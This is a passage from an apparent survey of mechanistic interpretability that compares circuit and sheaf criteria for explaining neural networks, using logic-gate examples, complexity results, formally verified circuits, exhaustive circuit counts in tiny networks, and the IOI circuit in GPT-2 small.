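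Experiments on mice show how much more researchers can learn by combining several kinds of silencing than by using one alone. When a mouse has to wait before moving, neurons in a region of the motor cortex become active during the delay in a pattern that predicts the movement. Both hemispheres have this region. Each side might sustain the activity by itself, the two sides might be redundant, or they might depend on each other.

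According to Hu and colleagues, briefly silencing one hemisphere disrupted its activity, which quickly returned to its earlier pattern once the silencing ended. When researchers silenced both hemispheres, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. The explanation that fits both results is that either hemisphere can sustain the preparatory activity, and that connections between them let one restore the other.

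A researcher who silenced only one side at a time might have concluded that neither side was necessary. If they had looked only for the smallest part that could sustain the activity, they might have stopped at a single hemisphere and missed the other hemisphere and the connections. The pair of experiments works much like Wang and colleagues' completeness formula, which removes several components at once because removing them one at a time can miss components that back each other up.

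Hu and colleagues use cases like these to distinguish claims that are easy to confuse. A component may contain information that the model doesn't use. If the model does use the information, changing the component shows that the component is causally relevant but not what it computes, which they call its causal role. Even knowing every component's role doesn't reveal the mechanism's organisation, meaning how those roles depend on one another.

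Hu and colleagues advise researchers to establish a component's role by stating what operation it performs, then predicting which later quantities should change after an intervention and which should stay the same. Researchers can do this with causal abstraction, a method that tests a proposed algorithm against a network's internal states. To establish the organisation, they can disturb particular inputs and paths, as in the mouse experiments. Hu and colleagues add that every result depends on how the researcher measured it, and that the choice of unit of explanation is itself a hypothesis. For example, attention heads may be the wrong unit if the same algorithm reappears in another model with different heads.

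Neither the circuit criterion nor the sheaf criterion requires identifying the roles of the parts, so a subgraph can satisfy either one even if nobody knows what any of its heads computes. When a subgraph performs the task alone, we learn that its parts and connections are sufficient. This is some evidence about how the parts are organised, but it doesn't show what the organisation is.

### Rebuilding the mechanism

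Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, also think that an explanation should describe a network's functional organisation, meaning the organised activities of the components that matter for its behaviour. They recommend that researchers follow three steps familiar from biology: break the behaviour into simpler functions, assign each function to a part of the network, and then rebuild the system from what they have learned.

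Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The team traced how groups of neurons in five early layers, with about 50,000 parameters (learned numbers), detect curves. Simple edge-like filters combine into short lines, then into longer lines and early curves, and then into full curves. To test this account, one team member set the weights of a new network by hand, following the same structure. The new network responded to images much as the original did.

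Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, meaning one that the account would probably have failed if it were false. Researchers rebuild the mechanism from scratch, following their own description of it, and the rebuilt version must work by itself. A piece cut out of the original network can work even if nobody understands it, but somebody had to understand the curve detector fairly well to build it by hand. The test is not conclusive, because two networks can respond alike while computing their answers differently.

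In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations with four properties. Such explanations concern the network itself rather than the larger software system around it, refer to real entities, trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, and could be proved false by evidence.

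An explanation is behaviourally faithful, in their terms, if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if the intermediate activations it predicts also match the model's at each layer. A sheaf could reproduce the model's answers and still fail this stricter test if setting the other edges to zero pushed its internal activations far from their normal values. The same could happen to a circuit under mean or interchange ablation, so the requirement doesn't favour either criterion. In both cases, researchers could compare the subgraph's activations, as well as its outputs, with those of the intact model.

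### One true mechanism or a useful one

Explanatory faithfulness requires something definite for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network that generalises well contains a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend the truth of scientific theories. If a theory keeps making accurate new predictions, it is probably close to the truth, because otherwise its success would be a miracle. Similarly, an explanation that keeps predicting a network's activations layer by layer is probably close to the ur-explanation.

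This argument better supports the claim that a successful explanation is roughly right than the claim that only one exists. If two different explanations predict the activations equally well, their success gives no reason to prefer either. Realists can reply that a network computes its answer in one particular way on each prompt, and that researchers can inspect every number involved. That seems right, but the full list of numbers is too long to be an explanation, and there may be more than one accurate way to shorten it.

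For a realist, an explanation has to include whatever the model actually uses, including any second pathway that produces the same answer. Causal relevance is therefore indispensable, although a test that disturbs one part at a time may miss a redundant pathway. A subgraph's ability to do the task alone is at most a clue to what the model uses. If two separate subgraphs can each do the task alone, a realist still has to find out whether the intact model uses both, one or neither.

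Pragmatists judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept part of this view, saying that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's purposes and the precision those purposes require. A pragmatist can choose a different criterion for each job. Standalone sufficiency suits someone who wants to extract a module, and sufficiency in context suits someone who wants to predict how changing the names in a prompt changes the answer. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know which parts are necessary and which others could take over.

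Prediction and control are also the main benefits that Kästner and Crook expect from mechanistic explanations. They describe CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which could mistake an apple for a phone if the apple had a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made it easy to explain the mistake and predict similar ones. A description that only reproduced CLIP's answers on ordinary photographs would not have helped with either, so a pragmatist who cares about unfamiliar inputs also has a reason to find out how the model works.

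## What the criteria select in small logic circuits, and what can be proved

The circuit and sheaf criteria are easiest to compare in a network small enough to work through by hand. Chen and colleagues use one in which two components feed a single output. Call the components A and B, and suppose that each is on (1) for the normal prompt and off (0) for the altered prompt. The network can combine them in three ways:

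| Gate | Output | Both on | Only A on | Only B on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(A + B − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Addition | A + 1.5B | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Both components have an altered value of 0, so interchange ablation and zero ablation do the same thing here. Any differences in what a researcher finds must come from the method of selection:

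| Method | AND | OR | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise one component at a time | A and B | neither | A and B |
| Denoise one component at a time | neither | A and B | A and B |
| Prune greedily, starting from the normal prompt | A and B | the last one tested | A and B |
| Find a minimal set that works alone | A and B | A or B | A and B |
| Also require the complement to fail | A and B | A and B | A and B |

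Noising starts with both components on. Turning either one off breaks the AND gate but leaves the OR gate's output at 1. Denoising starts with both off, so turning one on is enough for the OR gate and does nothing for the AND gate. (The imaginary mechanism that completed "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" was an AND gate.)

Greedy pruning, which ACDC uses, tests components one at a time and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output. Suppose it tests A first in the OR gate. The output stays at 1 because B is still on, so the algorithm deletes A. It then tests B, the output falls to 0, and it keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A, so which component it keeps depends only on the order of testing.

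Edge Pruning also keeps only one of the two components, but the mask's starting values determine which. Attribution patching finds neither, because the gradient is zero when both are on.

In the OR gate, minimality and completeness select different circuits. {A} is minimal but incomplete, because B still produces the answer when A is removed. {A, B} is complete but not minimal, because removing either component alone leaves the answer unchanged. {A, B} does pass Wang and colleagues' looser test of minimality, because each component matters once the other is removed.

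Requiring only that the complement fail would select too little from an AND gate. {A} would pass because removing A breaks the gate, even though A alone cannot do the task. Each requirement excludes selections that the other would wrongly accept, and together they select both components in all three gates.

The results for addition assume that the researcher wants to match the output closely. Suppose instead that the researcher measures accuracy, and the model answers correctly whenever the sum exceeds 0.8. Then either component is enough, so addition behaves like an OR gate. If the sum has to exceed 2, addition behaves like an AND gate. Whether two components count as redundant therefore depends partly on how the researcher scores the output.

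### Looking for gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues propose running both a noising search and a denoising search and comparing the results. They label an edge AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search finds it, and additive if both do. To check the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little damage. For additive edges, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

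They also deleted whole circuits from the model, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. The model did worse after losing a circuit from the combined search than after losing one of the same size from noising alone. When they kept the circuits and ablated everything else, the two kinds were about equally faithful. We would expect this from the small gates, since one pathway through an OR gate is enough for faithfulness, but deleting only that pathway leaves the other one working.

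The labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search, some additive edges will appear only in the noising search and be mislabelled as AND edges. Chen and colleagues keep the same number of edges in both searches because their measures of mislabelling were acceptable at that setting.

In the IOI circuit, the OR gates mostly join heads that do the same job. For example, several heads that detect the repeated name feed a head that steers the model away from that name. The AND gates tend to join heads with different jobs. An induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, needs input both from heads that detect duplicates and from heads that attend to the previous token. If this pattern is typical, a circuit that keeps one pathway through each OR gate might capture the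 algorithm correctly but omit some of the heads that carry it out.

### Asking more questions of two pathways

A researcher looking for the smallest sufficient set in an OR gate has two equally good answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) examines what it would take to choose between them. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis picked out regions that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The paper compares that result with interpretability methods that find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

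The example circuit has an input X, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A and B both copy X, and the output is A OR B. The candidate explanations are the empty set, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. To score a candidate, the researcher sets everything outside it to zero and compares the output with the full network's. With the empty set, the output is always 0, so it differs from the full network's with probability p. With any of the other three, the outputs always match.

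Minimality rules out {A, B} but leaves both {A} and {B}. No other rule that treats the components alike can single out one of them, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

Now suppose the researcher also tests what happens when A is forced to be 1. The full network outputs 1 whatever the input. But {B} gives A no role, so it predicts that the output will still equal X. That prediction is wrong whenever X is 0, which happens with probability 1 − p. {A} fails in the same way when B is forced to be 1. Only {A, B} predicts the output correctly in every case, so adding these tests selects the explanation that minimality had rejected. Forcing A to be 1 when X is 0 is a denoising experiment, the same kind that revealed both parts of Chen and colleagues' OR gate.

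*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* builds a general framework on this example. It treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, or surrogate, whose job is to answer a chosen set of causal questions. The researcher chooses the questions and how much weight each gets (μ), the kinds of explanation to allow (E), and a measure of error (D). The score of an explanation e in E is its average error:

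L(e) = average over questions q, weighted by μ, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest score. Adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer every question perfectly, so asking fewer questions can't narrow several such explanations to one. If several explanations tie for the lowest score, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

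The paper distinguishes two reasons why explanations can tie. One is that the researcher allows too many kinds of explanation, as when many statistical models fit the same data, and the remedy is to allow fewer. The other is overdetermination, which causes the tie in the OR gate and is remedied by asking more questions.

In this framework, standalone sufficiency and sufficiency in context are tests that use different questions. The paper holds that no set of questions is correct for every purpose, but that once a researcher has fixed the questions, it is a matter of fact which explanation answers them best. A researcher could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, so the paper says researchers should state which questions they chose.

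{B} fails only if we take it to mean that A does nothing. It is still true that B is one pathway that is enough for the task. In practice, a harder problem is choosing the interventions. The researcher in this example already knew which ones would separate the candidates, but in a large network a pathway may be active only in certain contexts, and the paper acknowledges that finding the right interventions is an open problem.

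### Backups and broken chains

Both pathways in an OR gate are active at once, but in preemption one cause produces the effect and stops a backup that would otherwise have produced it. For example, suppose A copies X, and B turns on only if X is 1 and A is 0. The output is again A OR B. When X is 1, A turns on and keeps B off, so A alone produces the output. But if a researcher sets A to zero, B turns on and the output stays at 1, which makes A look irrelevant.

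Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability researchers miss redundant causes because their experiments rest on a counterfactual theory of causation, in which one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. David Lewis, who developed the theory, recognised that a cause can fail this test, so he also counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependences links them.

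The preemption example contains such a chain. The signal on the edge from A to the output depends on A, and the output depends on that signal. Edge ablation, which overwrites only that edge with zero, reveals the cause that node ablation missed. B still receives A's normal value and stays off, so the output falls to 0.

The sheaf criterion works less well here. {A} produces the answer alone, but so does {B}, because setting A to zero turns B on. B never turns on in the intact network, so {B} passes the standalone test only because of the ablation. Requiring the complement to fail excludes both {A} and {B} and leaves {A, B}. This set correctly lists the components that can produce the answer, but it doesn't show that A normally produces it and B is a backup.

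Lewis's chains create a new difficulty because dependence is not always transitive. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would have died without ducking, and wouldn't have ducked without the boulder. But the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder, so survival doesn't depend on the boulder.

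Likewise, one component in a network may affect a second, and the second may affect the output, even though changing the first doesn't change the output. Mueller gives conditions under which dependence carries through a chain. One set of conditions requires that every path from the first component to the last runs through the middle one, and that the first can bring about every value of the middle one. The whole residual stream at a given layer can be a bottleneck of this kind, but a single head or neuron usually isn't.

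This can leave gaps in a circuit. Earlier work on Pythia 70M, a small language model, had found a circuit that continues numbered lists. It included a feature (a pattern of activity picked out by a separately trained network) that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no edges leading into that feature. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's activation as the output to explain. This revealed first-layer features that detect particular numbers, then features for sequences of numbers, and then features for increasing sequences.

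The search also found features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the prompts more than any general way of counting. Keeping every local dependence would make the graph too large to understand, but Mueller recommends keeping some when the goal is to predict how a model will generalise. For editing or pruning a model, keeping the components that directly affect the output may be enough.

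Testing the whole subgraph would expose a gap like the one in Pythia. If everything outside the circuit takes a zero or altered value, the list feature cannot receive the numbers in the normal prompt. Both kinds of sufficiency therefore require the circuit to include some route from the input, which causal relevance alone does not.

### How hard the search is

A network with n components has 2ⁿ possible subsets, so nobody can test them all in a model of useful size. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out when a faster search is possible. They studied multi-layer perceptrons and treated each neuron as a component. They use these definitions:

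- A sufficient circuit gives the same output as the full network when the researcher removes every other neuron.
- A minimal sufficient circuit has no smaller sufficient circuit inside it.
- A necessary circuit shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit.

In the OR gate, {A, B} is a necessary circuit but {A} is not, because {B} is sufficient without it. In the AND gate, {A} is necessary. The complement test selects the same sets. Necessity in this sense can be stricter than the usual ablation test, because disabling a necessary circuit must disable every sufficient circuit, including those that the intact network doesn't rely on.

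Adolfi and colleagues consider local versions of each problem, which concern particular inputs, and global versions, which concern every possible input. These are their main results:

| What the researcher wants to find | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small set that works alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A small set that works with interchange values elsewhere | NP-complete | NP-hard |
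| A small set whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small necessary circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential | polynomial time | open |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, but no algorithm can always find one in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed answer can be slow. For example, to confirm that a circuit works on all inputs, a researcher has to rule out a mismatch on every one.

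The first two rows correspond to standalone sufficiency and sufficiency in context. Both are NP-complete on given inputs, so neither criterion makes the search fundamentally easier than the other. Restricting the search to shallow networks or small circuits doesn't remove the difficulty, and Adolfi and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a good approximation to the smallest circuit. Counting the sufficient circuits is hard too, which is one reason exhaustive counts come from tiny networks.

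The tractable problem in the last row has a much weaker requirement. Removing one known neuron must break the circuit, but many of its other neurons may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. To find one, the algorithm first puts the neurons in a list. Removing them one by one from the start would turn the full network, which works, into the empty one, which doesn't, so at some point removing one more neuron must break the behaviour. The algorithm finds such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 15 tests for a graph with 32,000 components.

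Adolfi and colleagues suggest that ACDC often produces interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the harder problems in general. This would also help explain why its circuits can contain unnecessary parts or stop matching the model on new inputs.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show that the search is hard in every trained network. Computers often solve NP-complete problems of practical size, and the local problems marked NP-complete in the table can be translated into a standard logic problem that has good solvers. Trained networks might also have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, but nobody has identified exactly which features of real networks matter.

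### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit that passes every test on a sample of inputs may still fail on a slightly different input. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used neural network verification software to rule out such failures over continuous ranges. They certified two properties. In what follows, M(x) is the full network's output on input x, and C(x, a) is the circuit's output when the components outside it take the values a.

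The input guarantee fixes a and requires

|C(z, a) − M(z)| ≤ δ for every z within a distance ε of the chosen inputs.

The patching guarantee fixes the input x and requires

|C(x, a) − M(x)| ≤ δ for every a that the outside components take on some input in a chosen region.

Hadad and colleagues set *a* to zero when they tested the input guarantee, so the guarantee they tested is a strong form of standalone sufficiency. The patching guarantee is a strong form of sufficiency in context because it covers interchange ablation with every replacement input in the region instead of a few samples.

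To certify the input guarantee, they join the full network to a copy in which the outside components have fixed values. Both halves receive the same input. The verifier then tries to prove that no input in the region makes their outputs differ by more than δ. It calculates bounds on the outputs and splits the region into smaller pieces when the bounds are too loose. For the patching guarantee, the two halves receive different inputs, and the full network supplies the values of the copy's outside components.

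The patching guarantee can rule out a circuit that contains only one of the two pathways through an OR gate. On the altered prompt, components A and B are both off and the output should be 0. If the circuit is {A} and B takes its value from the normal prompt, the output becomes 1, so {A} fails. {B} fails in the same way, and only {A, B} passes on both prompts. The usual interchange test misses these failures because it puts altered values into a normal run but doesn't put normal values into an altered run.

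Hadad and colleagues applied their method to four small vision networks. For each network they built at least 100 circuits, each for a batch of three images, and compared them with circuits that they had tested only on the images themselves. The last two columns concern the input guarantee:

| Task | Components | Sampled circuits that passed verification | Average size, sampled and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
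| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 |

Most of the circuits found by sampling failed somewhere in the surrounding region, but adding a few components was usually enough to guarantee that they worked throughout it. Certifying a circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, while sampling took less than a second. Of the circuits found by patching with zeros or means, between 33% and 63% passed verification, depending on the network and the replacement value.

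Under a stronger guarantee, the circuit can include so much of the network that it explains little. When Hadad and colleagues increased the allowed change to each pixel from 0.01 to 0.05 on the digit task, the average certified circuit grew from about 16 neurons to about 29, nearly the whole network. On images of everyday objects, circuits with the patching guarantee used an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters.

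GPT-2 small has only 156 attention heads and MLP layers, but each is far larger than a component in these networks, and verifiers still work poorly on transformers. The certificates also cover only outputs, not what any neuron computes.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Their example is a network that receives x₁ and x₂ and combines six components by XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Component v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ both copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

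| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller part of it works | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer components works | {v₁} |

The circuit {v₁} copies x₂ directly, while {v₂, v₄}, which shares no components with it, recovers x₂ by cancelling x₁. Circuits that perform different computations can therefore both be subset-minimal. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* proves a more general result about sufficient subgraphs with little overlap.

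A greedy search that tests each component once can miss smaller circuits. Suppose a network computes P − Q + R, and P, Q and R all equal the input. Removing any one of them changes the output, so the search keeps all three. But R alone gives the same output, because P and Q cancel. An OR gate has the opposite problem, since each component looks unnecessary when tested alone although the network needs at least one of them.

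Hadad and colleagues prove that greedy pruning always finds a subset-minimal circuit if the test for a working circuit is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. The zero-ablation test isn't monotonic on P − Q + R, since {R} passes and {P, R} fails. They also show that a test is monotonic if it certifies both the input and patching guarantees, if the patching region includes the input region, and if any values that two groups of components can take separately are also possible together.

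The last condition is strong, because mixtures of values from different inputs may never occur in a real run. Without this condition, the proof does not guarantee that greedy pruning finds a subset-minimal circuit.

Monotonicity also connects sufficiency with the complement test. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal leaves no working circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest set containing at least one member of every blocking set is a smallest working circuit. For ordinary sufficiency in the AND gate, {A} and {B} are both blocking sets, so the circuit needs both components. In the OR gate, the only blocking set is {A, B}, so either component is enough.

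Researchers can use this to check whether a circuit is as small as possible without testing every alternative. Hadad and colleagues searched the digit network for blocking sets of up to three neurons, then calculated the smallest set of neurons that includes at least one from each blocking set. No circuit that meets the guarantees can be smaller than that set. In some runs, greedy pruning found a circuit of that size.

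## Counting every valid explanation in tiny networks

Researchers can test every subgraph of a trained network if the network is small enough. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using tiny multi-layer perceptrons that had learned logic functions such as XOR. They wanted to know whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability. They divided an explanation into where in the network the computation happens and what algorithm it follows.

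Researchers can start with "where", by finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpreting it, or with "what", by proposing an algorithm and then looking for the parts of the network that implement it. Méloux and colleagues tried both orders and found more than one perfect answer at every stage. In one network trained on XOR, 85 different circuits made no errors. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 circuit-interpretation pairs.

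### What the 85 circuits have in common

To test a circuit, the researcher deletes the neurons and connections outside it and checks whether the circuit still gives the right outputs. Suppose a neuron normally computes tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. If the circuit omits the connection from x₂, the neuron computes tanh(w₁x₁ + b). Deleting the connection sets its contribution to zero and leaves the trained weight w₁ and constant b unchanged.

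This tests standalone sufficiency, so the count of 85 mainly concerns the sheaf criterion. It doesn't show how many circuits would work if the missing connections had mean or interchange values, or which of the 85 the intact network relies on.

Méloux and colleagues scored circuits only by their errors, so they don't report how many of the 85 are also complete. Requiring completeness left only {A, B} in the OR gate, and it might rule out many of the 85 too. At least one subgraph would always remain, the whole network, because nothing outside it could do the task.

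It's less clear whether the demand would leave only one circuit. Two perfect circuits that share no connections lie inside each other's complements, but both could still pass if each complement also contains connections that make its answer wrong. Two circuits can also be counted separately when they differ by a single superfluous connection, so the 85 circuits may not be 85 different mechanisms.

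### Many readings of one circuit

A made-up network for XOR shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. Let s be the number of inputs that are on. One neuron computes tanh(2s − 1), another computes tanh(2s − 3), and the network outputs 1 if the first value exceeds the second by more than 0.5.

| Inputs on | First neuron | Second neuron | Difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.76 | −0.995 | 0.23 | 0 |
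| 1 | 0.76 | −0.76 | 1.52 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0 |

To describe these neurons as logic gates, a researcher has to decide which of their values count as 1. The obvious choice is positive values. The first neuron is then an OR gate, the second is an AND gate, and the output is "OR but not AND", which is XOR.

The researcher could instead draw the line for the first neuron between 0.76 and 0.995, and for the second between −0.995 and −0.76. The first neuron is then the AND gate and the second is the OR gate, and the account still gives the right output for every input. The researcher can also treat the low values of either or both neurons as 1, which brings the total to eight consistent readings. Six of these only rename the values in the other two, so a large count can exaggerate how much the readings disagree.

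An intervention distinguishes the two readings that really differ. Suppose one input is on, and the researcher changes the first neuron from 0.76 to −0.76. The difference falls to 0 and the network outputs 0, as the first reading predicts. On the second reading, both values count as 0, so the output should have stayed at 1.

The algorithm-first strategy relies on interventions like this one. Méloux and colleagues scored each match between an algorithm and the network by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. For two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect minimal mappings onto the XOR network. Interventions can therefore rule out some explanations that fit the ordinary outputs, but they left many in this network.

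The 85 circuits and the 159 mappings met different criteria. A circuit has to work after the researcher deletes everything else, while an algorithm's variables only have to respond correctly inside a network that is still running. Neither approach produced a unique explanation, so deletion is probably not the only reason that multiple explanations qualify.

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, or several criteria used together, as one way forward. They also suggest that uniqueness matters for understanding a network but may not matter if the goal is only to predict or control it. A third possibility is that some choices between explanations can't be settled, as in sciences where several valid theories coexist.

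### Trying to break the tie

The 2026 post series "Which Circuit is it?" tested whether stricter comparisons could reduce the number of candidates. The researchers trained a small network on XOR, with two hidden layers of two tanh neurons each. This network has ten connections, so there are 1,024 ways to keep or delete them.

Several sets of neurons could each do the task alone, and many of these sets did not contain one another. The same neurons could often do it with different connections. Choosing the circuit with the fewest connections didn't guarantee a unique choice, because differently wired circuits could tie for the fewest.

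The researchers first compared the circuits' outputs with the full network's on a wider range of inputs. When they added noise to the four ordinary inputs, all the circuits began to disagree with the network, but the two best candidates, 34 and 44, remained close. Next they tried inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) instead of (0, 1), for which the right answer is still 1. This didn't clearly separate the two candidates either.

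The researchers had trained this network on noisy inputs. When they trained another with almost no noise, its circuits' scores differed more, but the comparisons ranked the circuits differently. Circuit 44 performed better than circuit 47 under noise but worse on the distant inputs. Some circuits even outperformed the full network under noise. The researchers think the first network learned more of the ideal XOR function because it was trained with noise, so its circuits also behaved more sensibly on unfamiliar inputs. If so, a circuit's performance on such inputs may depend more on how the network was trained than on whether the circuit is the right explanation.

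They then changed the values of individual neurons. When they changed neurons inside a circuit, within their normal range, circuit 34 predicted the full network's response slightly better than circuit 44 did. Most circuits passed when the changes were extreme, so that test revealed little. They probably passed because tanh is nearly flat for large inputs. Changing neurons outside a circuit had almost no effect within the normal range, but extreme values disrupted every circuit's match with the network.

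*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth part of the series, treats the circuit as one unit and the rest of the network as another. It describes four tests, which exchange values between a normal run and an altered one:

| Test | What the researcher does | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Puts the circuit's normal values into the altered run | The normal output returns |
| Necessity | Puts the circuit's altered values into the normal run | The normal output disappears |
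| Completeness | Puts the normal values of everything outside the circuit into the altered run | The normal output does not return |
| Independence | Puts the altered values of everything outside the circuit into the normal run | The normal output remains |

The names differ somewhat from the usual ones. "Independence" is sufficiency in context with interchange values, and "completeness" is a version of the complement test that doesn't use zeros. In the OR gate, {A, B} passes all four tests, but {A} passes only sufficiency and independence, because B can produce the answer without A.

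In the XOR network, several circuits scored perfectly on sufficiency and necessity. Circuit 34 alone had the highest completeness score, and it also had the highest independence score. Changing what was outside the circuit therefore separated the candidates better than changing the circuit itself.

This is puzzling at first, because the sufficiency and independence tests both combine a normal circuit with altered surroundings. It probably happens because the saved values in the sufficiency test may already contain the finished answer, as in the "Nobel Peace" example. In the independence test, the circuit has to compute those values again while it receives altered values from outside. The independence test is therefore harder to pass and a better test of whether the circuit can do the computation.

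Even these tests did not narrow the candidates to one subgraph, because all versions of circuit 34 with the same neurons but different connections received the same scores. This tie is unavoidable when the researcher overwrites whole neurons, since each version then leads to the same experiment. Overwriting individual connections might separate the versions, but the series instead proposes examining the network's weights next.

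These experiments give some support to requiring completeness as well as sufficiency. But they cover only one small network and four ordinary inputs, and they show only that circuit 34 scored highest among the candidates, not that the network uses it.

### Are tiny networks unusually redundant?

XOR is a very simple function, and even a tiny network may have more neurons than it needs to compute it. Perhaps this spare capacity is why there are many valid explanations, and a network trained on a harder task would have only one.

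Méloux and colleagues reply that the problem persisted when they used larger networks, trained for longer, added noise or trained one network on several tasks at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the number of valid explanations rose steeply with network size. Méloux and colleagues also searched a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found 3,209 valid circuits.

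The trend with size isn't enough to answer the objection, because a larger network with the same simple task has even more spare capacity, so we would expect it to contain more alternatives. The networks trained on several tasks are better evidence because they perform more tasks with the same neurons. The digit network is also better evidence because its task is less artificial.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* varied these conditions in other small networks trained on logic functions. Widening the hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Task difficulty had a large effect. Networks trained on simpler tasks had one causal pathway but more redundant circuits. This partly supports the objection and suggests that many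 of the circuits in a count like 85 may be variants of the same pathway.

Finding a valid circuit, even one with a perfect score, can't show that training produced a mechanism worth explaining. A network with random weights also computes some function of its inputs once a researcher rounds its output to 0 or 1, and at least one subgraph, the whole network, reproduces that function perfectly. Exhaustive counts therefore need the same kind of control that Conmy and colleagues ran with scrambled weights.

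Exhaustive searches sometimes find only one answer. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five language models with GPT-2 small's design, trained the same way from different random starting points. They ran each model on one IOI prompt, replacing the values of selected heads with those from another prompt that had a different answer. In each model, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads switched the answer to the other prompt's name more than 90% of the time, and no single head did.

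This result is compatible with the 85 circuits, because He and colleagues left the rest of the model running and compared whole heads at the last token of the prompt. One pair of heads can carry the answer even if many different subgraphs could compute it in isolation. A pair that is unique in one model also may not have a counterpart in another. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Thirty small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, all performed their task perfectly, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

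Language models can also have several sufficient subgraphs for one task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports this in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

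## Do circuits found by patching work when run alone?

GPT-2 small has far too many subgraphs to test them all, but researchers can check whether a known circuit works alone. Most of these checks use IOI, because Wang and colleagues gave an unusually detailed account of what each head in their circuit does.

### The published IOI circuit

The circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes. On the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they work as follows:

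| Class | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name repeats |
| Induction heads | Send a similar signal, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
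| Name movers (3) | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers (2) | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name movers (8) | Take over if a researcher removes the name movers |

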